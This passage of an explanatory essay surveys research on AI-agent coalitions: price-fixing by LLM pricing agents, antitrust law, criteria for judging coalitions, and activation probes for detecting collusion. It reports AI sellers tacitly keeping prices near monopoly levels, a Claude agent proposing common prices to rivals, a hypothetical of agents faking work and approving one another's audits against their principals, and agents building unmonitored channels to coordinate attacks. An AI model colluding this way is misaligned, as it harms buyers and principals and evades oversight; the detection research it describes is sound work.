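The members' payoffs are exactly the same as in the honest register, so the same fine would make every agent contribute. A mediator could run the scheme, and attestation could show that every agent had posted its share. Agents that cared enough about one another would contribute without a fine. But ten batches bring the members 140 credits and cost everyone else 400.

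### Price-fixing by AI sellers

A cartel is a group of competitors that restrains competition, usually by keeping prices high, to share the profits a monopolist would earn. Its members also face a free-rider problem, since each would like the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four AI sellers. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. If all four sellers charged 2.05, each would earn 0.20 per round. If one cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each, about what they would earn under competition.

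The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and saw the last 20 rounds of prices. They couldn't communicate, and the prompt didn't mention coordination. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds, using each developer's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting. In the table, extra profit is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly, while consumer benefit is 100% under competition and 0% under monopoly.

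| Sellers | Extra profit | Average price | Consumer benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 32% |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 94% |

The GPT sellers didn't compete either. Their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. Markets with one seller of each kind were best for consumers, but mixing models didn't reliably lower prices.

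The sellers also shared the gains unequally. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek earned 87% of the extra profit available to each seller, while Gemini earned 59%. Gemini's high opening price had kept the market's prices up, but once prices settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time.

More sellers can make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents built on a DeepSeek reasoning model took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, four took 542, and five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. Collusion is easier for agents that can talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals, and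 later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

Most evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee cites research that found profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### High prices without a cartel

Economists use the term autonomous algorithmic collusion for above-competitive prices that algorithms produce without being designed to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes this definition from work by Fish and colleagues. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that high prices alone don't establish collusion, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish those who cheat.

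The test for punishment is to copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one suddenly charges 1.63, a rival that enforces the high price will cut its own in response. Among nine language models that set prices without special training, only one reliably punished the price cut. When the others kept prices high, they did so mostly through fixed habits that took little account of the market.

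Tran and Yu also trained small models against different opponents. Some learned to keep prices high because their training rival copied every price cut. Others learned to match cuts because their rival kept undercutting them. When each kind played against its own copy, both could earn the same cartel-like profits, but only the second kind enforced the high prices, and only in four of nine training runs. A regulator looking only at prices and profits couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

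Breaking up an enforced cartel means removing the punishment that sustains it, while agents that keep prices high out of bad habit may need only a different prompt or model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Sellers that chose a price every round after reading their rivals' past prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Sellers that only periodically updated a range of possible prices, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competition. Auditors would therefore have to examine what information an agent receives and how often it acts, as well as its model and prompt.

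Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a prompt forbidding collusion didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies to agreements between competitors. If ten agents signed a price-fixing contract, the contract would be evidence of such an agreement. Lee's sellers exchanged no messages, so the law might not apply to them, even though their customers paid almost as much as they would have under a monopoly.

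US courts are still deciding what counts as an agreement when competitors share software. In July 2026, an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used a common pricing platform. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) explains that the court relied on three allegations: the hotels gave the platform current, non-public data, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The ruling only lets the case proceed. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. If convicted, individuals could face up to ten years in prison and companies could be fined up to $100 million.

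European authorities are watching these cases. At a conference in December, Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, pointed to US concern about price-fixing by AI agents, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026).

The hotel case is relevant to a register coalition whose principals compete as resellers, because a mediator that collects each principal's spending limit holds information that competitors could use to fix prices. The coalition could reduce that risk by letting the mediator use the limits only to divide the register's cost. The blacklist would be riskier, since US courts have long treated some agreements to shut out a competitor as illegal boycotts.

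Good intentions don't guarantee antitrust approval either. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### Four questions to ask about a coalition

We can't tell the register from the blacklist by their members' payoffs, so a test for harmful coalitions has to take outsiders into account. Its criteria can include who gains, who loses, who may join and who can inspect the agreement.

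| Coalition | Who gains | Who pays | Who may join | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open register | All buyers | Members | Any buyer's agent | Anyone |
| Members-only register | Members | Members, and outsiders if fraud shifts to them | Any agent that pays the fee | Members and an outside auditor |
| Blacklist of rivals | Members | Accused sellers and their customers | Agents the founders choose | Members only |
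| Price-fixing agreement | Sellers | Buyers | Competing sellers | Members only |

A coalition should be judged mainly by who gains and who loses from it. One that leaves outsiders worse off needs a strong justification, however fairly it treats its members. But somebody has to decide which losses count. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion as AI agents cooperating in an undesired manner. Fraudulent sellers could call the register collusion on that description, since they don't want it. Their losses shouldn't count against the register, because they had no right to the money.

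When nobody can measure a coalition's gains and losses, who can join and how openly it operates are useful clues to whether it is harmful, but neither is conclusive. Open membership doesn't make a price cartel harmless, because the cartel works best if every seller joins. An honest fraud register might have to keep its checks secret so that sellers can't evade them, but it could still publish its rules, let accused sellers see the evidence against them and allow appeals. These measures would make the register more trustworthy, while a blacklist that adopted them would lose its value if buyers saw that its accusations had no basis.

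### Weaker agents inside and outside the coalition

A coalition that helps outsiders can still treat some of its members badly. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. In the register, an agent that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer might demand a side payment of 13.9 credits from each of the other nine. Each would still gain 0.1 credits by accepting, and the proposer would net 139.1.

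The coalition could prevent this by choosing the proposer at random and letting someone else make an offer if the members reject the first one. It could also fix the cost shares before the talks start. Fixed shares would help principals with weaker models most, since stronger models tend to get better deals. A mediator might not protect them. Sun and colleagues warn that agents could bribe a mediator to misreport private information, because no single agent would have the evidence to expose the deception.

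Other agents may never get into the coalition. A small business might not have the money for the audit deposit. A coalition that needs every promised contribution also has good reason to reject an agent that often forgets to pay. But the coalition can refuse to rely on such an agent's work and still let it read the register. Agents would still have a reason to join if members saw new entries a day before everyone else.

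Developers may have more say over membership than principals do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the French Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. If a coalition accepted only agents that met a standard written by those three companies, customers of smaller developers could be left out.

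### Agents that serve one another

Agents could also form a coalition against their own principals. Suppose each of the ten principals gives its agent 6 credits to check a batch of complaints. The agents could agree to publish invented names, approve one another's audits and spend the credits on tasks that earn them better reviews. Each principal would lose 6 credits instead of gaining 14, but the logs would still record that all ten agents had kept their promises.

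Agents can fail their principals without colluding with each other. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The strategies reinforced one another and left shoppers worse off.

Principals may not see such cooperation in the agents' messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which agents confined to isolated environments used a software flaw to build unmonitored channels between them, then coordinated attacks on third parties. In one test environment examined in the paper, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion.

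### Looking for coalitions inside the models

Researchers have therefore started looking for collusion in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on a card game with hidden signals. On all four models, the best method scored at least 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of colluding and honest groups and 0.5 means guessing. The probes worked only partly when agents colluded without being told to.

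Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suggest why. They added agents that received the instruction to collude but refused. The earlier type of probe couldn't distinguish refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the model's input, because it had mostly detected what the agents had been told rather than what they had decided.

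Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision. A probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude scored 0.73 without the instruction. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of honest groups, it caught only 45% of attempts to collude. That might be accurate enough to choose which agents to audit, but not to take anyone's deposit.

Another approach, from Berg, Schneider and Bailey's *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), measures how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, then divides the agents where those links are weakest. They trained 12 small agents in three groups of four, and each group contained two pairs. The method cleanly separated one group from the others in four of five runs and found all six pairs every time. When two agents swapped groups, it detected the change even though the agents' rewards soon returned to normal.

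The most useful result is that the method avoided a false alarm. Berg and colleagues separately trained 12 agents so that members of each group gave the same answers 98.4% of the time without any contact. Methods based only on behaviour wrongly identified three coalitions, while the internal measure identified none. Ten copies of one model that all avoid the same seller could likewise be mistaken for conspirators.

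The evidence for language models is more limited. Berg and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read about four people in two teams, so the "agents" were only names in a text. The method recovered the teams, but when the team labels contradicted who actually worked together, it grouped people by label. It also can't distinguish two agents that influence each other from two that merely receive the same information.

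All these methods need access to the models' internals, which competing developers are unlikely to give to one another's customers. And finding a coalition doesn't show whether it is harmful, since the ten agents that maintain an honest register are a coalition too.

### Goods that nearly everyone values

The largest possible coalition would fund something that almost everyone wants. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines a moral public good as something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Forethought is mainly concerned with a future in which people control vast resources.

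In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which they value at 1 and nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values at 0.001 per galaxy. Each person gets 1 if everyone chooses simulations, and 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 if everyone chooses civilisations.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. People will share some values and differ on others.
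2. They won't tire of either kind of good, so twice as much will be worth twice as much to them.
3. Enough people will share power. If each values private spending 1,000 times as much as the shared good, more than 1,000 people have to join before everyone gains.
4. Those people will find a way to make one another contribute.
5. What they agree to fund will really be worth having.

The first four premises imply that even fairly selfish people would agree to spend heavily on the shared good. The conclusion that this spending would make the future better also requires the fifth.

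Forethought uses a second example to show why it wants both shared power and coordination. In it, the world has $100 trillion to spend, and people value a dollar spent on private projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
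| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People's values may have nothing in common, in which case they have nothing to fund together. Even people who share some values may prefer a narrower coalition. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values national benefit 100 times as much as the good of everyone, so joining a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to that person as joining all 10 billion people. Groups might also agree on something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And a group with a shared goal is easier to threaten, because an enemy can target what all its members care about.

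Many donors seem to give a fixed share of their income, however much good each dollar does, so coordination wouldn't persuade them to give more. A ruler who had satisfied all their private wants might fund more of the shared good than billions of people who each had private wants to satisfy first.

Free riding is harder to overcome. In the galaxy example, a person who spent privately while everyone else contributed would get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Forethought models a contract for 1,000 people, each of whom gets one cent of value from every dollar spent on the shared good. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and gets at least $9 of value. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where everyone signs with the same probability, enough people sign only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who each get a thousandth of a cent per dollar, each signer would get $900 of value for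 $1 if the contract succeeded, but it would succeed only 0.001% of the time.

If the contract required everyone to sign, one mistaken refusal would stop the project. People could also change their own values so that they no longer wanted the good, and leave the others to pay for it. A principal could likewise delete a moral goal from its agent's instructions before the talks.

Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, which extends the reasoning of agents that cooperate because they are similar. A person who funds the shared good treats that choice as evidence that similar minds elsewhere, even in unreachable parts of the universe, will do the same. People who reason this way don't expect to free ride, and even a sole ruler can cooperate with those distant minds. But the argument only motivates people who accept evidential decision theory and believe that enough similar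 minds exist.

Forethought currently favours governments that tax people to fund goods they vote for. Taxation solves free riding by force, so it depends on voters keeping control of whoever collects the taxes. If one person or company took control of the taxes, it could spend the money for private benefit, as the sole owner does in the table. Taxation also makes people pay for goods they may not value, which a voluntary coalition can avoid.
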